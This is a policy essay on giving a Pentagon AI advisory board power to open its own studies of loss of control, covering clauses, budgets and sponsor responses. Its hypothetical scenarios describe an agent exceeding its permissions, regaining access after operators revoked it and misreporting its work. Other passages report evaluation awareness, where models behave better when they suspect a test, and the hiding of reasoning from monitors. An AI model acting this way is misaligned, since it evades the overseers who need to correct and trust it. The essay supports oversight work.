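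A better question would have described a specific case. The researchers could have asked officials what they would do if a board found, without being asked, that an AI agent in their program was widening its own permissions. Would they release the logs, order a review, or tell the board to return to its assigned topic? Even then, the answers might be too favorable, because people tend to describe themselves as more open-minded than they are when a deadline is near.

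### What the government did in 2026

Actions are better evidence than survey answers, and in 2026 they pointed both ways.

On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments on AI. Six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due a month later. The administration evidently accepts that a company should not be the only judge of its own AI. But these are requested audits of private companies, which choose and presumably pay their own auditors. The Pentagon did not agree to let anyone audit its use of AI.

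The Pentagon's January AI strategy is the clearest sign that defense sponsors have little tolerance for unrequested warnings. In it, the Department of War listed testing among the possible blockers and created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Officials must treat risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war". If an advisory board's right to warn came only from department policy, the Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive it.

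Other parts of the same memo could help a worried adviser. The Secretary wants feedback from the field "within days not years" and says failure speeds up learning. He also attacks data hoarding. The chief AI office may order the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and anyone who refuses its requests must justify the refusal within seven days. He meant to help people build AI faster, but the wording doesn't exclude people who want to know what an AI agent has been doing. If the chief AI office asked for the spare-parts agent's logs, the logistics command would have a hard time withholding them.

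The department's dispute with Anthropic is harder to interpret. The strategy called for contracts that allow "any lawful use" of AI. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Anthropic wanted to keep limits on the use of its model, Claude, and negotiations broke down in early 2026 over autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance. The department then brought in other suppliers. A current official told Washington Technology that press accounts had overstated the dispute and that the Pentagon simply wanted to set the safeguards itself.

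That explanation is plausible, and it distinguishes the dispute from an ordinary warning. A supplier that forbids certain uses takes a decision away from the official, while an adviser who reports a danger does not. But the distinction isn't completely clear. *Off Target* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, argues that the dispute arose partly because the two sides disagreed about how to handle unreliable or misaligned models. A company that believes its model isn't ready for a task may express this as a limit on use, and the customer may not recognize the warning behind it.

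Having eight suppliers could make the department either more or less willing to hear bad news. A warning about one company's agent is less threatening than it would have been in January, because the department can switch that agent off and use one of the seven others. But each company also knows that it can be replaced, and may hesitate to volunteer that its own model misbehaved in a test.

Commanders also have a self-interested reason to listen. Kane and Chaudhry, who think the Pentagon was right to remove many of its old barriers, point out that when no one has mapped how a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and work around it. They also report that the department missed its July deadline for showing early results from its priority AI projects. CNAS expects lack of trust to limit the military's use of AI more than lack of ability, because officials will hesitate to give a very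 capable agent wider access unless they are confident about what it is trying to do. An adviser could present a loss-of-control study as the quickest way to build that confidence.

Taken together, these signs suggest that the department would tolerate facts about its AI systems much more readily than conditions on their use.

### The sponsor's case against self-tasking

An under secretary with nothing to hide could reasonably oppose self-tasking authority. She might say that unrequested reports go unused, that other offices already cover the subject, and that advisers would pursue their own causes at public expense. She might add that every study of a secret weakness creates another chance of a leak, and that her engineers would stop speaking freely to advisers who could investigate anything they heard.

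She is right that an unrequested report starts without a reader. An official who commissions a study usually has a decision in mind for it to inform, while McNamara spent almost no time on the part of JASON's 1966 work that gave him nothing to try. But ordering a report doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it for long. The Pentagon adopted a set of AI ethics principles from one of its own advisory boards in 2020, and Washington Technology found no mention of them in the 2026 strategy. Officials may also use a report later. In March 2025, two months after the hacking board's members were dismissed, the Director of National Intelligence cited their Microsoft investigation in a Senate hearing, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner. It makes sense to keep unrequested studies small until an official shows interest.

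Duplication is also a fair complaint. By late 2026 Congress had ordered a Pentagon steering committee to study human override and a separate team to design ways of assessing AI models, and GAO had reviewed the Responsible AI program. Another body could burden the same program office with requests for the same documents. A board could avoid most of this by checking what others are doing before it starts, though secrecy would sometimes prevent it from finding out. Some overlap is worthwhile because a second review is a much smaller burden than a failure in the field, especially when the first review came from the people who run the program. The services may well care more about their own troops than a Pentagon testing office does, but they also want their programs to succeed.

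The hardest objection to dismiss is that members would use the board to advance their own causes. Steven Weinberg would not have joined the 1966 study if he had expected it to favor nuclear weapons. MeriTalk reported criticism of how the hacking board, whose members included people from the industry it studied, chose its incidents and members. Most people who volunteer to study loss of control will fear it, and some may have ties to groups that campaign on the subject. A board can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by requiring a majority of members to approve each study, stating in advance what result would be reassuring, and including someone who doubts the danger. But sponsors also have causes, including the success of their own programs, and at present those causes determine which questions get asked.

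Leaks are a danger, because a list of ways to make a military AI agent disobey would be very useful to an enemy. But the same secrecy rules apply whoever asks the question. Dyson, Weinberg and their colleagues kept their nuclear study secret until the Pentagon released it, though they had probably proposed the topic themselves. Garwin made his case from public information. There is no good evidence that advisers who choose their own topics leak more than others. A frustrated expert with an official channel may even be less tempted to call a reporter, though that is also a guess. A sponsor could reasonably insist that the board limit how many people see each study.

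The largest practical drawback would probably be that sponsors' staff would speak less candidly. Suppose an engineer remarks during a briefing that the spare-parts agent "sometimes finds its own way into things". If that remark led to a six-month inquiry, the next engineer would read from approved slides. The Atomic Energy Commission raised a similar objection in 1957, when Congress made the reactor committee's reports public.

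Aviation offers a partial answer. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots and controllers report their own mistakes, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalize people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A board could likewise promise engineers that it won't name them or share their comments with anyone who evaluates their work. It should also take any concern to the engineer's program manager first, so that he doesn't hear about it from his boss. Companies need similar protection. Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and CNAS warns that if government buyers punish a developer for suspicious-looking reasoning, the developer may train the model to hide it. Sponsors who want candor must not punish people or companies for bad news, even when it comes from a study they didn't request.

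These objections are better reasons to limit a self-tasking power than to refuse one. A sponsor who raises them in good faith should be willing to discuss the limits.

### Which warnings would a sponsor tolerate?

Suppose the board member delivered her warning about the spare-parts agent as a general forecast, such as a paper predicting that AI agents will become harder to control over the next three years. The under secretary would almost certainly tolerate it because it is easy to ignore. It criticizes no one and requires no decision, so she can thank the board and file it. When experts' estimates are as scattered as those in the 2026 survey, she can also find a respectable expert who is less worried. A forecast still has some value, since it may persuade an official to ask for a proper study.

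A test result on a system already in use is more uncomfortable. The board might, for example, run the agent 40 times on a copy of the network and find that it opened the forbidden database in 11 runs, and that in four of those it found another way in after operators had revoked its access. The under secretary might be annoyed that the board had looked, but her own staff could repeat the test, and she wouldn't need an opinion about superintelligence to understand the result. Most respondents to the 2026 survey would probably respect such a result, since 74 percent rated testing and evaluation as effective against catastrophic AI risks, the highest figure for any safeguard.

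Timing would matter a great deal. If the command had to wait for the test before deploying the agent, officials might treat the test as a blocker under the January strategy. The same test on an agent that had been running since spring would look like the quick feedback from the field that the Secretary asked for. An adviser can use this incentive, though it is somewhat perverse because finding a problem before deployment is safer.

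Even with a test result, the sponsor might not accept the warning about misalignment. The easiest response is to close the second route into the database, record a permissions bug and move on. That would be an improvement, but it would not show whether the agent had learned to seek access in general. The difference matters because, according to CNAS, making an unreliable system more capable usually helps, while making a misaligned one more capable can make it better at pursuing the wrong aim. The board would have to say what result would distinguish an unreliable agent from a misaligned one. For example, it could ask the staff to put a different forbidden resource within the agent's reach and see whether the agent tried to use it.

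A clean test result would be harder to interpret than a bad one, because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. In some of Anthropic's tests for misalignment, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 percent for the model before it. When researchers suppressed that awareness, it misbehaved more. An under secretary who heard that the agent had passed might relax too soon. The board would have to warn her against that, which would be awkward because she hadn't wanted the test.

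Sponsors are least likely to tolerate a warning that calls for halting the program. To comply, a sponsor would have to stop something she has promised to deliver, and rivals who want her budget can use the warning against her. If it becomes public, she has to defend the program or admit a mistake. Garwin's testimony against the supersonic transport was a warning of this kind. Officials can accept a halt when their own people bring them the evidence. OpenAI's September pause, for example, was the company's own decision about its own system, and it lasted less than two weeks.

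A board that believed a halt was necessary would be more likely to persuade the sponsor with a narrower request. It could ask the command to freeze the agent's permissions for ten days while staff repeated the test, and to keep ordering parts in the meantime. If the agent were selecting targets instead of ordering parts, the board might have to request a full halt anyway and accept that this might permanently damage its relationship with the sponsor.

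A sponsor would therefore be most likely to tolerate a general forecast, but most likely to both tolerate and act on a private, repeatable test result with a cheap remedy. Wohlstetter's study and Agnew's lock had most of those features. The board member can write a forecast from public sources, but she needs money, a copy of the network and the logs to run the test.

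## Writing a self-tasking power, clause by clause

A rule that gave the board member money, a copy of the network and the logs would also have to specify who chooses the question. Several published plans for AI oversight bodies address this in very different ways.

### Who picks the question in published proposals

Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, an article from the Biden administration years, comes closest to military AI. It proposes that Congress either enlarge the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, or create a new authority modeled on it to oversee all AI in national security systems. Each agency would have to report every such system it used or planned to use to the oversight body, so its members could decide where to look. Members could read classified records, obtain company records through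 a subpoena from the Attorney General, and recommend that an agency stop using a system.

That is very close to self-tasking authority. But the members' job would be to protect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and a planning agent that hides its mistakes from a general may not threaten any of them. In February 2025, Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* counted the privacy board among the bodies the new administration was taking apart.

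In other proposals, incidents determine what a body examines. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI companies notify a government agency of incidents and that the agency then help change their safety procedures. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggests that an investigative board could look for the root causes of significant AI incidents. Having to wait for an incident makes it harder for board members to pursue their personal interests, but an agent that hides its failures well might never produce one.

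*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) would give scientists more choice. An expert committee would define the mandates of four working groups and suggest topics for special reports. One group would cover AI's capabilities and risks, including loss of control. A council of 40 governments could rewrite the annual report by a two-thirds vote, but the special reports would not need its approval.

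Draft terms from July 2025 (United Nations, 2025) described a panel of 40 experts that would summarize existing research each year and write thematic briefs "as it deems necessary". That wording gives the experts some say over their subjects. However, the agreement behind the panel covers only non-military matters, and CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Even after the panel had published a preliminary report, Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* found it unclear "whether the Panel even sets its own agenda".

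The EU has the plainest wording. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members of the AI Act's scientific panel may start an alert or another panel task on their own initiative "at any time". But the Commission pays them only for tasks that its AI Office has requested. Only a member whom officials have appointed to lead a task can request a company's data, and the request needs the support of a third of the panel. A member who starts work alone may therefore have neither pay nor data. *The Law of Stop* (2026) similarly objects that the panel can raise concerns but cannot compel access or require anyone to act.

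### Eight illustrative clauses

The clauses below illustrate a self-tasking power for a board like the Pentagon's Science, Technology and Innovation Board. They are not taken from any bill, and the deadlines and percentages are only starting points. They are meant to provide all four things a body needs (authority, money, access and a reply), because the European panel's members have the authority without much of the rest.

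1. Any board member may propose a question in writing. So may any cleared employee or contractor who works with the system.
2. A third of the members can open a preliminary inquiry, which may cost up to $100,000 and last up to 60 days. A full study needs a majority.
3. The question must be whether people can reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system that the department uses or has decided to use.
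4. The department reserves 10 percent of the board's annual operating budget for these studies, and only the board may commit the money.
5. When a study opens, its named members and staff have a need to know the records listed in its plan. The office that holds the records must provide them within 14 days.
6. Only the Deputy Secretary may refuse a study or a record. The refusal must be in writing and must explain how the work would endanger a current operation, expose an intelligence source or duplicate a study already under way. It lapses after 90 days unless the Deputy Secretary renews it.
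7. The board and the armed services committees in Congress receive every refusal within 14 days. If an office misses a deadline, that counts as a refusal.
8. The under secretary answers each recommendation within 45 days, in writing and with reasons.

The first clause lets in people from outside the board because an engineer who runs an agent every day will probably notice trouble before a professor who attends four meetings a year. A recent precedent is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on advanced AI companies that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Its confidential reporting channel would accept incident reports from any member of the public, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post criticizes the bill for having no whistleblower protections, so an employee could be fired for making a report. The illustrative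 clause could fail in the same way, so the board should at least keep the proposer's name from the sponsor.

The European panel already requires votes from a third of its members for a data request and a majority for an alert. With the same thresholds, 11 members of a 33-member board could open an inquiry and 17 could open a full study. The likely problem is that busy part-time members won't answer their email. The European rules allow a "silence procedure", in which a proposal typically passes if nobody objects by a deadline. This would suit a small inquiry but not a full study, which should have the explicit support of 17 members.

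The subject clause is the hardest to write. If it said "AI safety", members could study almost anything, and if it required an incident, they would have to wait for one. The list of incidents in Obernolte's bill includes loss of control but is too narrow to copy. It counts deception only when a model deceives its developer, and only "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". This would exclude an agent that misled a military planner, or one that the board caught in its own test. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

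Even with better wording, a command could argue that a study of its agent amounts to advice on whether to renew the vendor's contract, which the board's charter forbids. The board could avoid this objection by reporting how the agent behaves and making no recommendation about buying it.

The access clause is modeled on the privacy board's powers to see classified records and take a dispute to the head of the agency. Its weak point is that the study plan must list the records members want before they know which records exist. The inventory of AI systems proposed in Just Security would help. The clause also doesn't cover the vendor's training records, so the department would need to include a right of access to them in its AI contracts. To reduce the risk of leaks, the board could adopt the European rule that only the people working on a task can see the data, and only for a limited time.

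The Secretary of Defense already has to give Congress reasons for stopping an inspector general's inquiry. The European AI Office must give its panel reasons for refusing a data request, and it reports regularly to a board of national representatives on the requests it has received. The Pentagon would probably cite duplication most often when refusing a study, since somebody in a large department is nearly always studying something similar. If it cites duplication, it should have to name the other study and say when that study will finish.

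Notices to Congress fail if nobody there reads them. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes proposals to notify Congress of certain national security decisions about AI and to create a Joint Committee on AI. The staff of such a committee would have a reason to read the notices.

The 45-day reply deadline comes from the law on the nuclear facilities safety board. The European AI Office has only two weeks to process an alert, but it can close one without taking any measures. A sponsor could likewise meet the 45-day deadline with a reply that promises only to take the matter seriously and keep monitoring it. Requiring the sponsor to accept or reject each recommendation separately would make that harder.

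### What $708,000 would buy

The Science, Technology and Innovation Board's charter puts the board's annual operating cost at $7,077,675, with $6,563,000 for contracts and travel and $514,675 for the equivalent of three full-time staff. Ten percent of the total is about $708,000 a year.

JASON's work for NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, gives a rough idea of what a study costs. In June 2019 the agency agreed to pay $5 million for three studies over eight months, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019). If all the money went to the studies, each cost about $1.7 million. The board's yearly reserve would cover about 42 percent of such a study, so the members could afford one about every two years and five months.

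The comparison is rough. NNSA described the contract as paying for "program management and logistic support", so some of the $5 million kept JASON running, whereas the Pentagon would already be paying for the board's offices and staff. The studies also varied in size. For the one on aging plutonium, NNSA and JASON agreed to start with a letter report and do a longer study only if they needed one.

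The price also grew. Federal Compass' *Contract Award to MITRE Corporation for Program Management and Logistic Support*, a commercial copy of federal contract data, shows $12 million in orders under the same contract. If all of it paid for three studies, each cost $4 million. Defense Daily reported that Congress had since told NNSA to have JASON assess a new warhead, the W87-1. Some of the money may have gone to that. MITRE's whole JASON contract brought in only about $6 million in fiscal year 2017, according to ExchangeMonitor. The number of studies that covered is unclear, but if it was ten, they cost about $600,000 each.

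The board's three staff cost about $172,000 each, so $708,000 would pay for about four people for a year at that rate. Engineers with clearances, and the computers they need, might cost twice as much, in which case the money would cover two people. That is plenty for a test of one agent, but not enough for a broad review of military AI. Dyson and his colleagues needed only three months of combined work for their nuclear study, though they had no software to run.

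A department could get around the money clause in two ways. It could halve the board's budget, which would also halve a reserve set as a percentage of it, so a minimum in dollars would be safer. Or it could delay a study until the money expired at the end of the fiscal year. To prevent that, Congress, which decides how long federal money stays available, would have to let the board carry the reserve over. JASON's yearly block funding in the 1960s had a similar weakness.

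### Statute, charter or contract

The same eight clauses would work differently depending on where someone wrote them down.

| | Statute | Charter | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants the power | Congress | The department | The agency that pays and the organization that runs the group |
| When it could start | After the next defense bill, at best | When the department files a new charter | At the next award or amendment |
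| Whom it binds | The department, including its record holders and the official who must reply | The board and, if the Secretary insists, other Pentagon offices | Only the parties who signed |
| How it ends | Congress repeals it, or the seats go empty | The department amends it or lets it lapse after two years | It expires, or the agency cancels it |

A charter is the easiest place to try self-tasking. The department could keep the rule that the board works only on "specific, written tasks" and add an exception for questions its members vote to open. Under FACA, a federal officer would still have to approve the agenda, so the Secretary would need to instruct that officer to list any question that passes the vote.

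For a group like JASON, a contract would be more natural. An agency could use the order that already pays for the group's meetings and secure rooms to also fund questions that members choose. But a contract can't oblige a command that never signed it to hand over its logs, and the agency could decline to renew it, as happened to JASON in 2019.

A statute is slower to obtain but much harder to take away, and only a statute can require an unwilling department to give the reply and the notice to Congress. Even a statute doesn't protect members from dismissal. In 2026 President Trump dismissed every member of the National Science Board, which Congress created to oversee the National Science Foundation, according to PYMNTS (2026).

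A willing under secretary could first grant the power in a charter, and two years of experience would show which deadlines were unrealistic. But a sponsor willing to grant the power is also the least likely to leave loss-of-control questions unasked. The clauses on access, refusal and reply would eventually have to go into a statute, because those are the ones a reluctant sponsor would want to drop.

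### One question and four responses

Suppose the board has this power, and the member who noticed the spare-parts agent's odd log entries proposes a broader question. Do the AI agents that help write military plans behave differently when they believe they are being tested? If they do, the department's tests could make its agents look safer than they are.

Fourteen of the 33 members vote for an inquiry. The staff spend $60,000 reviewing the test reports on one planning agent and find that every test was set in an obviously invented country. Nineteen members then vote for a full $450,000 study. The staff will give the agent 200 planning tasks on a copy of the network, where no plan can reach a real unit. They will run each task twice, once with signs of an exercise, such as made-up place names, and once with every sign of ordinary work. In both versions, they will count how often the agent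 exceeds its permissions or misreports what it has done.

Nobody can observe what an agent believes, so the staff can only change the clues and see whether its behavior changes. Suppose it breaks the rules in 2 of 200 runs that look like exercises and in 15 of 200 that look real. That gap is unlikely to be luck, but the agent may handle real place names less carefully without having any notion of a test. The staff would have to vary one clue at a time to find out. If they found no gap, the agent might be behaving consistently, or it might have recognized both versions as tests.

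If the under secretary agrees to the study, the command provides the software and logs within 14 days. The inquiry takes 60 days, the tests 90 and the reply 45, so the board has its answer in about seven months. She might offer to adopt the study as an ordinary tasking and pay for it herself. That would save the reserve for something else, but it would give her control of the terms of reference. The members should accept only if she leaves their question unchanged.

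She might instead delay without objecting. On the thirteenth day, the command could ask the board to define "planning agent", and two weeks later it could ask about the format of the logs. The European regulation allows this kind of delay. Its two-week limit runs from the receipt of a complete request, and the AI Office can make the request incomplete again by asking for more information at any time before it decides. The illustrative clauses need another sentence, allowing each office one request for clarification and at most seven extra days. After that, silence would count as a refusal and would be reported to Congress.

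Third, the command might hand over the software but withhold the logs, with the Deputy Secretary's signature, on the grounds that the logs describe plans for a current operation. If that is true, the members could ask for logs from an operation that has ended, or build their realistic tasks from old training exercises. If neither were available, they could test the commercial version of the model on an invented network, as GAO might. That test would miss how the command had set up the agent, and they should state that limitation on the first page of the report. If the command's reason looked false, they could take the matter to the inspector general, who has a stronger right to the records.

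Finally, the Deputy Secretary might refuse the whole study. The board has no appeal, so it would have to stop, but it could spend the rest of its reserve on another question. The armed services committees would receive the reasons within 14 days and could ask for a briefing, order the study in the next defense bill or do nothing. A careful official might well refuse to let outsiders examine a planning system in the middle of a war, so the refusal would not be evidence that the agent misbehaves. To keep the study blocked, the Deputy Secretary would have to sign the refusal again after 90 days. If the refusals continued after the operation had ended, Congress would have good reason to order the study itself.

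### Could the members capture the agenda?

Companies and officials who face investigation understandably fear a body that can investigate whatever it likes. The National Transportation Safety Board met this objection when it proposed a rule on investigating commercial space accidents. According to SpaceNews, one company warned that the wording could give the board "unlimited and non-statutory authority to initiate incident investigations", even when nobody was seriously hurt and no vehicle was damaged. An AI board with the illustrative power would do what that company feared, because its purpose is to investigate before anything has gone wrong. A few determined members could use the power to repeatedly examine the AI agents of a company they dislike.

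Published selection criteria would help. In 2018 Congress told the transportation safety board to build an accident database, partly to improve "the selection of accidents for investigation", according to a law on GovInfo. An AI board has no such record of accidents to draw on, but it could score each proposed question on a few points:

- how much the agent can do without a person's approval
- how hard it would be to undo its mistakes
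- how many people depend on it
- whether anyone else has examined it

If members passed over a high-scoring question to pursue a favorite, the sponsor could point to the scores. This check is imperfect because the people who want a study also score it.

Outside review could catch some of that. Each year, GAO or the National Academies could read every question the board had opened or rejected, including the classified ones, and report whether the choices followed the criteria. A reviewer who also read each study plan in advance could find a biased test before the board paid for it, but this would add weeks to every study, so the annual review alone seems better.

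Conflict-of-interest rules would be of limited help, because most of them concern ties to industry. The European panel bars anyone with a contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence, but a member paid by a group that campaigns against advanced AI would only have to declare the salary. A board that chooses its own questions should apply the same rule to both kinds of tie, though it might then struggle to find 33 experts.

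The drafters must also decide who appoints the members. FAS (2020) argued that JASON's studies were hard to skew because JASON picked its own members, so no administration could fill it with political allies. But scientists who choose their colleagues will often choose people who share their worries, and if they also choose the questions, nobody outside the group has a say in either. A self-tasking board should probably let someone else appoint at least some of its members, even though a department might then appoint people who always vote no.

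The 10 percent limit may be the most reliable check. If a faction captured the agenda, it would control about $708,000 a year, and the department's officials would still choose the questions for the other 90 percent of the budget.
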